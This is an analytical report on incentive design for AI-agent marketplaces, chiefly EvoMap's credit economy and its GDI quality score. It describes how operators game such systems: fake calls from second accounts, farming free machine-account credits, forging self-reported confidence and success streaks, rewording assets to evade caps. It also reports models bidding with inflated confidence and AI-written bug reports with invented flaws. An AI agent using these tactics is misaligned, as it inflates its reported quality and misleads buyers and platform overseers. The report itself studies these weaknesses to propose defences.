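The effect of a growing stock of credits depends on who sets the prices. Where requesters choose their own bounties, larger balances should push rewards up, and 80 credits will buy less work than before. A price fixed by the platform stays the same but influences behaviour less, because a publishing cost of 2 will hardly deter an agent with 5,000 credits. If people can exchange credits for currency, the platform has to supply the cash or lower the exchange rate.

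EvoMap offers withdrawals to creators who have earned credits through marketplace sales and bounties, perhaps to exclude promotion rewards. However, an operator could turn its promotion rewards into sales credits by using them to buy assets from its own second account.

A platform could stop the growth by paying promotion rewards from a fixed pool. Suppose it sets aside 50,000 credits a day and promotes 25,000 assets, which is close to EvoMap's average if agents published everything in the snapshot during the 47 days of the study. Each promotion then pays 2 credits. At a 75% promotion rate and a publishing cost of 2 credits, agents need 2.67 credits per promotion to break even on unused assets, so some of them will stop publishing. The reward per promotion then rises until promotions level off at about 18,750 a day. The pool limits the supply of credits, but most of the pool would still go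 to unused assets, and agents that publish useful assets would get the same small share as everyone else.

### Four ways to change the schedule

Wang and colleagues chose to pay EpochX contributors only when their assets are used. On EvoMap, contributors gained an average of 13 credits on an unused asset, but would have lost 2 without the promotion reward.

Bulk publishing might continue anyway. By the lower estimate above, calls were worth about 10 credits per published asset, so an operator with average assets would still have gained 8 credits on each. A late copy in a crowded topic would do much worse than average, so the change would mainly discourage copies. New assets would also earn their publishers nothing until they were found.

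The obvious way for an operator to cheat is to call its own assets from a second account. If the platform pays authors 5 credits per call and charges callers 3, each of these calls earns the operator 2 credits. The platform can remove this profit by charging callers more than it pays authors and keeping the difference as a commission. With a price of 5 credits and a 15% commission, each fake call costs the operator 0.75 credits.

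Some fake calls would still be profitable, because usage counts towards the quality score. On EvoMap, raising an asset's score from 40 to 41 lifts its rate from 2 credits per call to 5. An asset that then receives 1,300 genuine calls would earn an extra 3,900 credits.

Free credits make fake calls even cheaper. According to a May 2026 version of its guide, EvoMap let agents open machine accounts without a human owner. The guide's example shows a starting balance of 100 credits, and the limit was three new accounts per internet address per hour. At that rate, one address could collect 7,200 credits a day. The accounts could also transfer credits to each other, so an operator could pool the starting credits without faking any calls, unless the platform blocked such transfers. A platform could reduce the problem by paying authors only for calls that the caller funds with earned credits.

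With a 20-credit reward and a 75% promotion rate, the average unused asset stops being profitable when the publishing fee rises to 15 credits. At that fee, the platform collects as many credits from publishing as it creates in promotion rewards.

However, a higher fee makes sense only once the platform has a score it can trust. If the score is easy to forge, the fee falls hardest on honest authors. With a fee of 15 credits, an honest newcomer with a promotion rate of 50% loses an average of 5 credits per asset before any calls, while an operator that inflates its scores and is promoted every time gains 5.

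Other platforms have set prices well above EvoMap's. A price list for an agent marketplace on Glama gives new agents 100 credits and charges 50 to publish a product, so a newcomer starts with enough to publish two. Superteam's *Submission Credits* describes a ration instead of a price. Each bounty entry costs one credit, and users receive three credits a month, which expire if unused. A win earns one extra credit for the following month. This limits how many entries even a rich operator can submit, but anyone who can open a second account gets three more a month.

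A platform could pay 2 credits when it promotes an asset and the other 18 only after several outside agents have called it. Authors would then lose half a credit on average on an unused asset, but still earn the full 20 on a used one.

The delayed part of the payment has to be smaller than the cost of faking the condition for it. If a fake call costs 0.75 credits in commission, three fake calls cost 2.25 credits and would release a delayed payment of 18. The platform would have to require at least 24 calls to make cheating unprofitable, and many honest assets would never receive that many. Checking that the callers have different owners would allow a lower number, but this is difficult where new identities are easy to create.

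Who receives the delayed payment also matters. FailMemory, a service that lets agents look up failures reported by others, gives a contributor 10 lookup credits for a report, up to 1,000 a day per wallet, but only if the contributor is the third signer to report that failure pattern. The first agent to report a new failure may therefore earn nothing, while an agent that waits for two others can collect. An operator with three wallets can supply all three reports itself.

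Tarakan's *Credit economy* (2026), a design note for a project that records security findings, describes a system that rewards the discoverer instead. The system creates credits only when a finding's status is settled, and it pays whoever first published a verified finding 50 credits. Nobody can buy the credits. This seems the better model for a library of assets, because confirming a known fix is easier than finding a new one. Its weakness is that it depends entirely on the verification.

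EvoMap could limit the pay for each topic by reducing the reward for each successive promotion. Its topics averaged about 150 assets. At a promotion rate of 75% and 20 credits per promotion, rewards for such a topic would total 2,250 credits. If the first promoted asset earned 20 credits, the second 10, the third 6.67 and so on, even 150 promotions would cost the platform only about 112 credits.

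The cap would not apply to most of the library, since 59% of EvoMap's assets did not belong to any topic. Ye and colleagues interpret these assets as highly specific, but their method required at least 50 assets to form a topic, so a group of 40 near-copies would not have counted as one. A platform with a cap would need to allow smaller groups and base them on what assets do rather than on their summaries. Authors write the summaries, so an operator could reword each one until the asset appeared to start a new topic.

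A cap also rewards speed over quality. An agent that uploads a rough fix on the first day gets 20 credits, while one that uploads a much better fix a month later might get 0.13 credits as the 150th to upload. The later agent would have to earn its income from calls, and agents already tend to choose the older asset.

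## Building a quality score and protecting it from false reports

EvoMap's quality score, the Global Desirability Index (GDI), governs promotion and pay per call. An operator who can raise an asset's GDI without improving the asset can earn more.

### How EvoMap calculates the GDI

Ye and colleagues give the official formula at the time of their study, February and March 2026:

GDI = 0.35 × Intrinsic + 0.30 × Usage + 0.20 × Social + 0.15 × Freshness

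Each part runs from 0 to 100, and an asset needs a GDI of at least 25 for promotion. According to EvoMap's *Evolution Mechanism*, Usage counts fetches, distinct fetchers and successful runs, and each extra one adds less to the score. Social covers votes, reviews and whether others could reproduce the result. Freshness halves about every 62 days unless another agent fetches, votes on or verifies the asset.

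Intrinsic is the average of six numbers between 0 and 1. The table shows the results of the printed formula for three profiles that Ye and colleagues later tested.

| Part of Intrinsic | How the formula scores it | Worst profile | Median profile | Optimal profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the solution works | The stated figure | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Success streak | Passes in a row ÷ 10, up to 1 | 0 | 1 (323 passes) | 1 (10 passes) |
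| Size of the change | 1 − (files × lines ÷ 1,000), but not below 0 | 0 (8 files, 300 lines) | 0.94 (2 files, 30 lines) | 0.995 (1 file, 5 lines) |
| Triggers | Number ÷ 5, up to 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Summary | Characters ÷ 200, up to 1 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Author's reputation | Reputation ÷ 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Average** | | **0.18** | **0.78** | **0.91** |

The author supplies every input to Intrinsic except the reputation. The Hub can't verify the author's confidence, streak or change size. It can count the triggers and the characters in the summary, but the author can easily add more of either. EvoMap's *What is GEP?* describes Intrinsic as "code analysis, test coverage", so a buyer who read only that page would think the platform had examined the code.

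Some of the terms are poor measures even when authors tell the truth. Renaming a function across 20 files might change 60 lines. Multiplying files by lines gives 1,200, so this routine edit scores 0 for size, while rewriting 500 lines of a single file scores 0.5.

### Does the discount for new agents explain the Hub's scores?

When Ye and colleagues published assets with these profiles, the Hub returned Intrinsic scores of 0.18 for the worst, 0.60 for the median and 0.65 for the optimal. The printed formula gives the right score for the worst profile but much too high a score for the other two.

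EvoMap does have a rule that lowers such scores. According to the April 2026 version of its reputation guide, self-reported values count in full only for agents with a reputation of 70 or more. A new agent starts at 50, where the values count for 65%. Assets that pass an AI check of their content get another 20 percentage points.

Applying the 65% to all five self-reported parts gives 0.14, 0.53 and 0.62, which is too low for every profile. Applying 85% gives 0.16, 0.67 and 0.79, which is too low for the worst profile and too high for the other two. No single discount on all five parts can fit, because the worst profile shows no sign of a discount.

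A different version of the formula fits much better:

Intrinsic ≈ (0.65 × confidence + streak + size + triggers + summary) ÷ 8 + 0.12

Here the streak term is 0.65 × passes ÷ 10, up to 1, and the 0.12 covers reputation and anything else that stayed the same across the tests. The formula gives 0.18, 0.60 and 0.66, and comes within 0.01 of the Hub's average for every profile in the study. It is an inference from those averages and doesn't appear in EvoMap's documents. If it is right, the discount applies only to confidence and the streak, and explains less than half of the gap for the median and optimal profiles. Most of the rest comes from counting each self-reported part as an eighth of Intrinsic instead of a sixth.

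This would also let an agent cancel the discount on its streak by claiming a longer one. A new agent that claims 10 passes gets 0.65 for its streak, but one that claims 16 gets the maximum score. The tests support this. A profile with 323 claimed passes, five triggers and a summary of only 139 characters reached a GDI of 40.3, slightly above the 40.2 of the supposedly optimal profile, which claimed 10 passes.

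### Why four measures behave like one

Most of the GDI barely affects how assets rank, because nearly all assets score about the same on it. In Ye and colleagues' data, 99% of assets had no votes, and 99% had a Usage score below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Usage officially carries 30% of the weight, but among those assets it could change the GDI by at most 3 points. Going from the worst profile's Intrinsic score to the optimal profile's changes the GDI by about 16 points.

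Ye and colleagues checked whether the Hub follows its official formula by fitting an equation to the scores it had assigned:

GDI = 0.35 × Intrinsic + 0.29 × Usage + 0.17 × Social + 0.10 × Freshness − 1.38

The fitted equation accounts for 99.5% of the variation in the scores (R² = 0.995). This is strong evidence of how the Hub combines the four parts, but it doesn't show whether a high GDI goes with good work. The weights for Social and Freshness came out lower than in the official formula, but the difference may not be real. Almost no assets had votes and 73% were less than 30 days old, so there was little variation from which to estimate those two weights.

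Ye and colleagues conclude that the GDI collapses into a single measure dominated by Intrinsic. That is mostly right, but Freshness still matters a little. Its half-life is 62 days, so an asset loses about 4 points in its first month without activity at the official weight, or about 3 at the fitted weight. If any fetch restores those points, an operator could recover them by fetching its own asset from a second account.

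For the new assets in the experiment, the relationship is simpler still:

GDI ≈ 35 × Intrinsic + 17.5

A new asset therefore gets 17.5 points before anyone has used it or voted on it. It needs only 7.5 more for promotion, which requires an Intrinsic score of 0.21.

EvoMap lists five further conditions for automatic promotion: Intrinsic of at least 0.4, confidence of at least 0.5, a streak of at least 1, a reputation of at least 30, and no majority of validators reporting failure. This list may be newer than the experiment, which included profiles that would have failed it. Under the relationship above, a new asset with an Intrinsic score of 0.4 has a GDI of 31.5, so any new asset that meets the Intrinsic condition would also pass the GDI threshold of 25. Authors can meet the conditions on Intrinsic, confidence and the streak by entering suitable numbers, and new agents start with enough reputation.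 The only remaining check is the validators' reports, and validators run whatever commands the author supplied, if any.

### Forging a score

To measure the effect false reports could have, Ye and colleagues needed assets that differed only in what their authors claimed. They used abstracts of academic papers as the content and had a language model write the summaries and triggers. Newly registered agents then published these texts as Capsules, with about 30 runs for each profile. Agents can't delete uploads from the Hub, so Ye and colleagues marked theirs as tests in the trigger text.

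| Profile | GDI | Percentile among promoted Capsules |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 23.9 | 2nd |
| Median | 38.6 | 65th |
| Optimal | 40.2 | 75th |
| Optimal, but with a large change | 36.0 | 52nd |
| Optimal, but with one trigger | 36.8 | 57th |
| Optimal, but with a short summary | 37.2 | 59th |
| Optimal, but with no success streak | 37.5 | 60th |
| Optimal, but with low confidence | 37.8 | 62nd |

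With the median profile, an abstract labelled as a test and containing no patch scored higher than about 65% of promoted Capsules, which is perhaps the most damaging result. However, the experiment didn't compare it with working code that made the same claims, so it doesn't show how many extra points real content would earn. If the formula inferred above is right, passing the AI content check would have added at most 2 points.

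Moving from the median profile to the optimal one gained only 1.6 points, or ten percentile points, so an operator whose claims already look typical has little to gain. The gap between the worst and optimal profiles is 16.3 points, but the worst profile reports a confidence of 0.10 and no successful runs, which few authors would do.

The ten-point figure probably understates what a typical author could gain, because the median profile's streak of 323 passes doesn't look typical. In a separate test, Ye and colleagues varied one field at a time across the range in their data, and the middle value for the streak was 4. A profile with 4 passes and otherwise median claims scored 35.4, at the 47th percentile. Switching from that profile to the optimal one raises the score by 4.8 points and the rank by about 28 percentile points.

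Changing the reported size had the largest effect of any single field, but this doesn't mean that the Hub gives size more weight. The worst profile's size score falls to zero, while the profile still gets some credit for its one trigger and its 50-character summary. Confidence and the streak probably matter less because of the discount for new agents. The effects of the five fields are close to additive, although Ye and colleagues say the fields compound one another. The five separate drops in Intrinsic add up to 0.455, and changing all five fields at once lowers it by 0.467.

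It is unclear how many operators forged their claims. Only six promoted Capsules had the full optimal profile, and only 1.4% listed a change as small as the optimal one. But an operator can benefit without perfect numbers, and an invented streak of 12 looks the same in the records as a real one. EvoMap's integration guide, in a copy from March 2026 or later, advises agents to keep their changes small and maintain high confidence and success streaks. An agent that fills in those fields itself can appear to follow this advice by entering the recommended values, without changing its work.

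### Removing or checking what sellers report

An agent can inflate a self-reported number with almost no effort, so in the earlier model of real and inflated quality, the best pay rate for that number would be close to zero. A score that determines payment should therefore give a self-reported number no weight unless someone else can check it.

The Hub could easily check the reported size of a change. EvoMap's client software already calculates it with Git, a standard tool for tracking changes to files. The Hub could require authors to upload the list of changes, then count the files and lines itself. For success streaks, it could count only runs on machines the author doesn't control. Counting triggers or characters more carefully wouldn't help, since the Hub can already count both and neither count measures whether the asset works.

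Confidence is harder, because nobody can prove that an agent felt less than 99% sure. But a platform can make an honest figure the most profitable one. It could deduct a penalty proportional to:

(*C* − *X*)²

*C* is the stated confidence, and *X* is 1 if the asset later works and 0 if it fails. Suppose an agent's repairs work 60% of the time. Its average penalty is 0.39 if it reports 0.99, and 0.24, the lowest possible, if it reports 0.60. The penalty works only if the platform eventually finds out whether the repair worked, so the platform would have to test a random sample of the assets that nobody uses. The penalty also has to outweigh whatever the agent gains by sounding confident, which is easiest to ensure if stated confidence earns nothing in advance.

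Self-reports may still be worth keeping, because honest authors know things about their work that the platform doesn't. Ye and colleagues found that assets with higher Intrinsic scores were more likely to find users, but this may be because the Hub can sort assets by GDI and those assets appeared near the top. A platform could still show buyers authors' claims, labelled as such, without using them to rank assets or set pay.

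Without the self-reports, EvoMap's scores for the 98% of assets that no agent had called would differ little except by age and the author's reputation. The similarity would fairly reflect how little information the platform has about them.

### Treating a missing signal as unknown

An asset with no calls might be useless or just new, but the GDI counts the missing calls as zero usage either way. Even with a perfect Intrinsic score, a new asset in the experiment could not have exceeded 52.5 points without use or votes, which was too low for the two highest pay rates.

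Giving untested assets a low score is reasonable for deciding pay, since the platform has no reason yet to pay them a high rate. It works less well for search results. Agents are less likely to find an asset with a low score, so it may get no calls and its score stays low.

Leaving out the missing parts and rescaling the rest would be worse. Take a new asset with an Intrinsic score of 0.60 and full marks for Freshness. Without Usage and Social, its GDI would be:

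(0.35 × 60 + 0.15 × 100) ÷ 0.50 = 72

The asset would move from the 2-credit band to the 8-credit band because nobody had used it. The weight on the intrinsic score would also double to 70%, making false reports twice as valuable. Filling the gap with the average for used assets has a similar problem, because agents chose those assets over the unused ones.

A better method starts from a neutral value and moves away from it as evidence arrives. *Why Evaluator Accuracy Changes Everything About On-Chain Reputation*, a forum proposal for rating people who back or oppose agents with their own money, includes a formula that would also suit assets:

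adjusted rate = 0.5 + (success rate − 0.5) × (1 − e^(−*n*/5))

An unused asset (*n* = 0) scores 0.5. One success in one attempt raises the score only to 0.59, while nine successes in ten attempts raise it to 0.85. *SwarmScore V1* (Stone, 2026) proposes a rating for agents that also scales with volume, based on verified runs and payment records. Such ratings still need a check on who supplied the volume.

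The neutral value also creates a loophole. An asset that has failed all ten times has an adjusted rate of 0.07, but its author can reword it and upload it again to get back to 0.5. The platform could reduce the benefit by basing pay on a cautious estimate, which stays low until there is enough evidence. EvoMap already calculates two versions of the GDI, a lower bound for ranking and promotion and an average for display. But a cautious estimate of Usage can't correct an Intrinsic score that the author has made up.

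A platform can also pay to test assets whose quality it doesn't know. Testing every asset in the study would have been expensive, but testing each one only when an agent first asked for it would have taken about one-fiftieth as many tests. The first buyer would have to wait for the result, and until then the platform would label the asset "untested" instead of giving it a low score.

### Adding or multiplying

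Adding the parts of a score lets strength in one make up for weakness in another. Suppose a platform gives equal weight to whether a repair works, how fast it runs and how readable the code is. A fast, readable repair that fixes nothing scores 0, 1 and 1, for an average of 0.67. A working repair that scores 0.5 for speed and 0.4 for readability averages 0.63 and ranks below it.

If the platform multiplies the three numbers instead, the useless repair scores 0 and the working one scores 0.20. Rotifer, a project for sharing and ranking reusable agent skills, multiplies its factors for this reason. In its *Fitness Model F(g)*, the factors include success rate, usefulness to callers and robustness, and a zero for any of them makes the whole score zero. Rotifer uses a weighted average for its separate reputation score, which covers a longer period.

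If any component of a score is self-reported, false reports are more dangerous when the components are multiplied than when they are added. In EvoMap's additive score, raising the stated confidence from 0.10 to 0.99 added 2.4 points to a GDI of 37.8, an increase of about 6%. If confidence were a factor in a product, the same false report would multiply the score by almost ten.

Missing data also does more harm when the parts of a score are multiplied. If EvoMap multiplied the four parts of the GDI and counted missing calls as zero, nearly every unused asset would score zero, including good new ones.

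It would be safer to multiply only by results that the platform has checked, and to add the qualities that buyers can trade against each other. For the repair to the hanging program, the score could be:

score = *V* × (0.5 + 0.3 × speed + 0.2 × readability)

*V* is 1 if the repair passes the platform's own hidden tests and 0 otherwise. A working repair therefore scores at least 0.5, even if it is slow or untidy, and a broken one scores 0.

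The tests must be reliable, because one wrong result now removes the whole score. If a test fails one good repair in ten at random, the platform could rerun it after a first failure and reject only repairs that fail twice. If the errors are independent, it would reject one good repair in a hundred. But if the test has a consistent fault, such as a time limit too short for a correct repair, rerunning it will give the same wrong result.

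## Opening a task to one agent, to bidders or to all comers

The platform has to decide how many agents may attempt a repair. It can give the job to the first agent that claims it, let the requester choose one of several bidders, or hold an open contest in which every entrant writes a full repair and one gets paid.

### Three ways to assign the same repair

Under a first-to-claim rule, the first agent to claim a task gets the sole right to work on it until a deadline. The agent submits a repair, someone checks it, and the platform either pays or reopens the task. The platform needs no information about the agents. However, the fastest agent to claim a task may be a poor programmer, and an agent can claim hundreds of tasks and decide later which to attempt. Short deadlines limit how long it can keep other agents from working on them.

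With sealed bids, each agent privately sends a price, usually with a plan. The requester picks one contractor and later checks one repair. The losers have only had to read the task and bid. But the requester has to judge each bidder's chance of success before seeing any work.

An open contest does not need that forecast because the requester compares finished repairs. But several agents do the same job, and someone has to check all the results.

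| Form | Needed in advance | To check | Suitable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to claim | Nothing about the agents | One repair at a time | Cheap, routine work with a reliable test |
| Sealed bids | Each bidder's price and chance of success | One repair | Costly work where agents differ in skill or price |
| Open contest | Nothing about the agents | Every repair | Hard or urgent work where approaches vary and checking is cheap |

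### How much work an open contest wastes

Economists often model a contest as a lottery in which effort buys tickets. In a Tullock contest, an agent that supplies a quarter of the total effort has a quarter of the chances of winning. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) gives a formula for the equilibrium, the point at which no agent would gain by changing its own effort. For *n* equal agents and a prize *V*, it reduces to:

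effort per agent = *V* × (*n* − 1)/*n*²

With a prize of 80 credits, this gives:

| Equal agents | Each spends | All spend | Average profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 5 | 12.8 | 64 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 3.8 | 76 | 0.2 |

The requester uses only one of the repairs. With five agents, the winning repair gets 12.8 credits' worth of work and the four losing repairs get 51.2 in total. With 20 agents, the winning repair gets only 3.8 credits' worth and the 19 losing repairs get 72.2 in total. Adding agents wastes more work and makes each repair worse.

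A larger prize doesn't reduce the proportion wasted. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) notes that in the classic Tullock contest, where costs are proportional to effort, contestants spend the same share of the prize whatever its size. If the requester doubles the reward to 160 credits, five agents will spend a total of 128.

Sometimes an agent can't adjust its effort and only decides whether to run once. Suppose an entry costs 4 credits and the winner is effectively random. Each of *n* entrants can expect to win 80/*n* credits on average, so agents keep joining until there are 20 of them and their combined costs equal the 80-credit prize. After EvoMap's 15% commission, the winner would receive 68 credits and entry would stop at 17 agents.

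### Limiting the number of entrants

*Digging for Golden Carrots* (Taylor, 1995) studied tournaments in which a sponsor promises a fixed prize for the most valuable innovation. Restricting entry was better than leaving it open, because each researcher worked less as the number of contestants grew. *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments* (Fullerton and McAfee, 1999) found that the best number of competitors is two in a large class of contests, and proposed auctioning the places to help pick the right two.

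*Optimal Design of Research Contests* (Che and Gale, 2003) also concludes that the buyer should invite two suppliers. Each does the work and then names the prize it wants, so the buyer can weigh each result against its price. If one supplier is more efficient, the buyer should handicap it.

The Tullock model helps explain the handicap. Two equal agents competing for 80 credits supply 20 units of effort each. If one agent's costs double, it cuts its effort to about 9 units, and the stronger agent, facing weaker competition, cuts its own to about 18. A handicap makes the contest closer, so the stronger agent has to keep its effort up.

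Evidence from real contests gives less support to a strict limit on entrants. *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments* (Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti) examined 2,775 contestants in 755 software contests that assigned people to groups at random. Most contestants did worse when they faced more rivals, but the most skilled did better. A requester who needs only the best program may therefore want more entrants than one who cares about the average. These contestants were people, and an agent's effort may depend more on its operator's budget than on the number of rivals.

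### When many attempts are worth their cost

Agents may also succeed or fail because they happen to try different approaches. Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, give a condition for running a weaker agent alongside a stronger one:

*v* × (1 − *p*ₛ) × *p*_w > *c*_w

Here *v* is the value of a working repair, *p*ₛ and *p*_w are the stronger and weaker agents' chances of success, and *c*_w is the cost of the weaker agent's attempt. If a repair is worth 200 credits and the stronger and weaker agents' chances are 80% and 60%, the weaker agent's attempt adds 200 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 24 credits of value, so it is worth running if it costs less than 24 credits.

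The same reasoning applies to larger contests. Suppose each attempt at a hard repair costs 4 credits and has a 20% chance of success. Each attempt up to the 11th adds more value than it costs, and 11 attempts give the requester and agents a combined gain of about 139 credits. With 20 attempts the gain is still 118. For an easy repair with an 80% success rate, three attempts are best and yield 186 credits, while 20 yield only 120. Overcrowding therefore costs much more on easy tasks. If the requester also spends 3 credits checking each entry, the best number of attempts for the hard repair drops from 11 to 8.

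These figures assume that agents fail independently, which is far from true of current models. On 50 programming tasks in Fradkin and Krishnan's study, the best of six models solved 37, and the six between them solved 42. If each model had solved just half the tasks and failures were independent, the six would have left fewer than one task unsolved on average, but they left eight. In a contest among 20 agents that run on the same model, the attempts would probably vary even less.

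A requester with time to wait can open the task to a second agent only after the first has failed. This gives the same chance of eventual success with fewer attempts. An open contest is mainly worth the extra attempts when time is short, or when there is no clear pass mark and the requester wants the best of several results.

### One prize or several

In 1902 the scientist Francis Galton asked how to divide £100 between the two best competitors, and suggested a ratio of three to one. *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (Moldovanu and Sela, 2000) models the same question, assuming that contestants know their own ability but not their rivals', and that the organiser wants as much total effort as possible.

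A single prize draws the most total effort if contestants' costs rise in proportion to effort or more slowly. Increasing the first prize makes all contestants try harder, especially the most able. Adding a second prize encourages contestants of average ability, but the most able ease off because they lose less by coming second. If costs rise faster than effort, the extra work from the middle group can outweigh the work lost from the most able, and several prizes may be better. In one of Moldovanu and Sela's examples, several prizes are still better even when entry fees keep out the weakest contestants.

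Agents can need far more computation to make the last improvements. When Fradkin and Krishnan gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a better working environment and twice as much time, it solved 35 of the 50 tasks instead of 24, but used about 74 times as many tokens. That suggests a second prize might help on hard tasks. But the model of prizes behind this suggestion maximises total effort, which suits a platform that wants many useful assets better than a requester who needs one program fixed.

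Another option is to divide the prize according to what each contestant achieves. *Entry into Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2010) reports an experiment with people in which this attracted more entrants and produced more in total than a single prize. In an agent market, an operator could collect several shares by submitting near-copies of one solution from different accounts.

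### Do agents know their own chances?

Bidding avoids duplicate work only if the bids contain useful information. Fradkin and Krishnan asked six models to read 93 real programming tasks and predict whether they would solve each one in one attempt and how many tokens they would need.

| Model | Average stated chance | Actual success | Tokens predicted | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 |
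| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 |

The models succeeded about equally often but differed widely in confidence, and all of them underestimated their token use. Only the two Claude models predicted success on individual tasks better than a forecast that gave every task the average success rate. Newer models may do better, and a market can cheaply repeat the test on its own tasks.

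To see how these errors would affect an auction, Fradkin and Krishnan calculated the lowest price at which each model would expect to break even if it paid a $2 penalty for failure:

lowest bid = (token cost + 2 × (1 − *p*))/*p*

For an attempt that costs $0.05, an agent that states an 80% chance of success bids $0.56, while one that states 93% bids $0.20. At 63% the bid is $1.25, which could never win because the simulation set the buyer's maximum price at random between $0 and $1. GPT-5.2 won only 5.4% of its auctions and made $0.006 per task, compared with $0.385 if it had known which tasks it could solve. Gemini won 84.6% and made $0.303 per task, the highest profit of the six. Overconfidence can therefore be profitable, at least when a bidder faces a price limit instead of rivals.

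Fradkin and Krishnan also ran a small market in which the six models bid for the 50 tasks and a different model could retry after a failure. The market solved 29 tasks, compared with 24 for GPT-5.2 working alone in the same environment. A second run solved only 23, partly because Gemini's confident bids won it tasks that other models would have done better. A central router, a model that assigned the tasks without bidding, solved 27. Telling each bidder about its past success rate and overconfidence raised the market's result to 28. Since two runs of the same market differed by six tasks, these comparisons don't show whether bidding is better or worse than central assignment.

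Fradkin and Krishnan suggest a scoring auction, which ranks bids on price and quality together and takes quality from evidence such as past accuracy. Suppose a repair is worth 200 credits and the requester pays only for success. Agent A asks for 40 credits and claims a 95% chance, but has succeeded 60% of the time on similar work. Agent B asks for 60, claims 80% and has succeeded 85% of the time. The requester's expected gain is:

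| | Using the stated chance | Using the past record |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.95 × 160 = 152 | 0.60 × 160 = 96 |
| Agent B | 0.80 × 140 = 112 | 0.85 × 140 = 119 |

Taking the past record into account changes the winner from A to B. The record helps less with new agents, and it can't show that a usually reliable agent will fail on this particular task. In the simulated auctions, notes on past performance made the models' forecasts more accurate, but average profit hardly changed, going from $0.085 to $0.082 per task.

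### Bidding in simulated markets

In *DIAGON*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) built a market of 25 agents that ran on five models and had five kinds of skill. In each round, agents posted tasks and submitted sealed bids, each with a price and a plan. The poster chose a contractor, who did the work at its own expense. The poster then paid between 50% and 100% of the winning bid. The 234 tasks came from existing benchmarks, so the researchers could grade the work with scores that the posters didn't see. They ran the market ten times for 24 rounds each.

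After computing costs, each completed task was worth 1.58 times as much as when agents did all their own tasks. This figure depends partly on the rewards, which Liu and colleagues set at five times a reference cost before adjusting for difficulty. Posters underpaid for 14% of adequate work. They recognised excellent work and obvious failures, but what they paid for partly successful, low-scoring results had little to do with quality.

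Bidding, choosing and evaluating used so many tokens that contracts for single tasks weren't worthwhile, so each contract had to cover a batch of ten similar units. For one small repair, a first-to-claim rule could easily use fewer tokens than an auction.

When agents could see which model their partners ran on, they traded much less with agents that ran on other models, and the work didn't improve. Replacing the poorest agents six times as fast reduced the quality of the work and the agents' wealth.

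*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulated a labour market in which agents chose each round between bidding for jobs and training to improve a skill. When agents could see the previous round's winning prices, later winning bids averaged 61% of the posted budget, compared with 71% when prices were hidden. The lower prices saved clients money, but agents also trained less. A platform that wants its agents to improve might therefore keep winning bids private.

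Paying agents based on the quality of their work, instead of a flat fee, raised clients' average benefit from 0.31 to 0.66 on the study's scale. In some versions of the simulation, agents didn't train more, so better skills may not explain the whole increase. The main experiments also calculated the quality of each job from a hidden skill number instead of having agents do real work. In a real market, someone has to judge quality before paying for it, which the posters in Liu and colleagues' market had trouble doing.

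### What happened to EvoMap's bounties

EvoMap's bounties were open to competing submissions, but tasks received only 1.3 on average. Since 18% of tasks were resolved, about one submission in seven won.

Only 55% of resolved bounties offered credits, so many winners received none. If the average reward was close to the median of 80 credits, the average submission earned about 5 credits after commission, less than the average unused asset did. Operators who could publish in bulk therefore had little reason to compete for bounties.

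Unresolved bounties that offered credits had a lower median reward of 50 credits. Ye and colleagues conclude that credits were the main reason some bounties succeeded. They based this on finding no consistent effect of timing, and on 49% of resolved tasks having titles very similar to those of unresolved ones. Higher rewards may have attracted better work, but requesters who offered more may also have written clearer tasks or chosen winners more carefully. EvoMap could separate these explanations by adding credits to randomly chosen bounties.

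The top 10% of agents took 74% of the credits from resolved bounties. They may have been more capable or just entered more often. In Chiu and colleagues' simulation, earnings became more concentrated when agents could take many jobs at once, even though the agents in that test acted at random. Adding more types of job reduced this inequality, with the Gini index (0 means equal shares, 1 means one agent gets everything) falling from 0.70 with one type to 0.24 with 64.

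### A flood of cheap reports

The best-documented flood of machine-written entries hit curl, a free data-transfer program with billions of installations. From 2019 the project offered a bug bounty, a reward for anyone who reported a real security flaw, and it paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. More than 15% of reports used to describe a real flaw, but in 2025 the share fell below 5% as people sent in reports that language models had written and partly invented.

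Checking a report took much more work than writing one. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that assessing a report took anything from hours to several days and usually involved several of the security team's seven members. Three or four reports were arriving each week at the time.

The curl project tried less drastic remedies first. According to the Linux news site LWN, the project asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banned reporters could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. At the end of January 2026 curl stopped paying for reports, and its current policy still offers no rewards.

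After curl ended its bounty, reports fell at first, but by April the project was receiving about twice as many as in 2025, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026). Nearly all involved AI, but most were now good, and the share of confirmed vulnerabilities had recovered to 15–16%. Ending the bounty may have driven away people who were guessing for money. But AI tools also improved during those months, and more than two dozen other projects noticed the same trend, so curl's experience can't show how much ending the bounty contributed.

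By autumn the accurate reports had become a burden too. In his weekly report of 24 October 2026, Stenberg counted about ten new ones a day, which would take 20 hours a day to check even at two hours each. His slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) add that better reports take longer to assess and that people running the same tools send in duplicates. The project could not discard AI-written reports unread either. Stenberg (2026) argues in *ignore the slop* that many point to actual problems and that ignoring them would leave users exposed.

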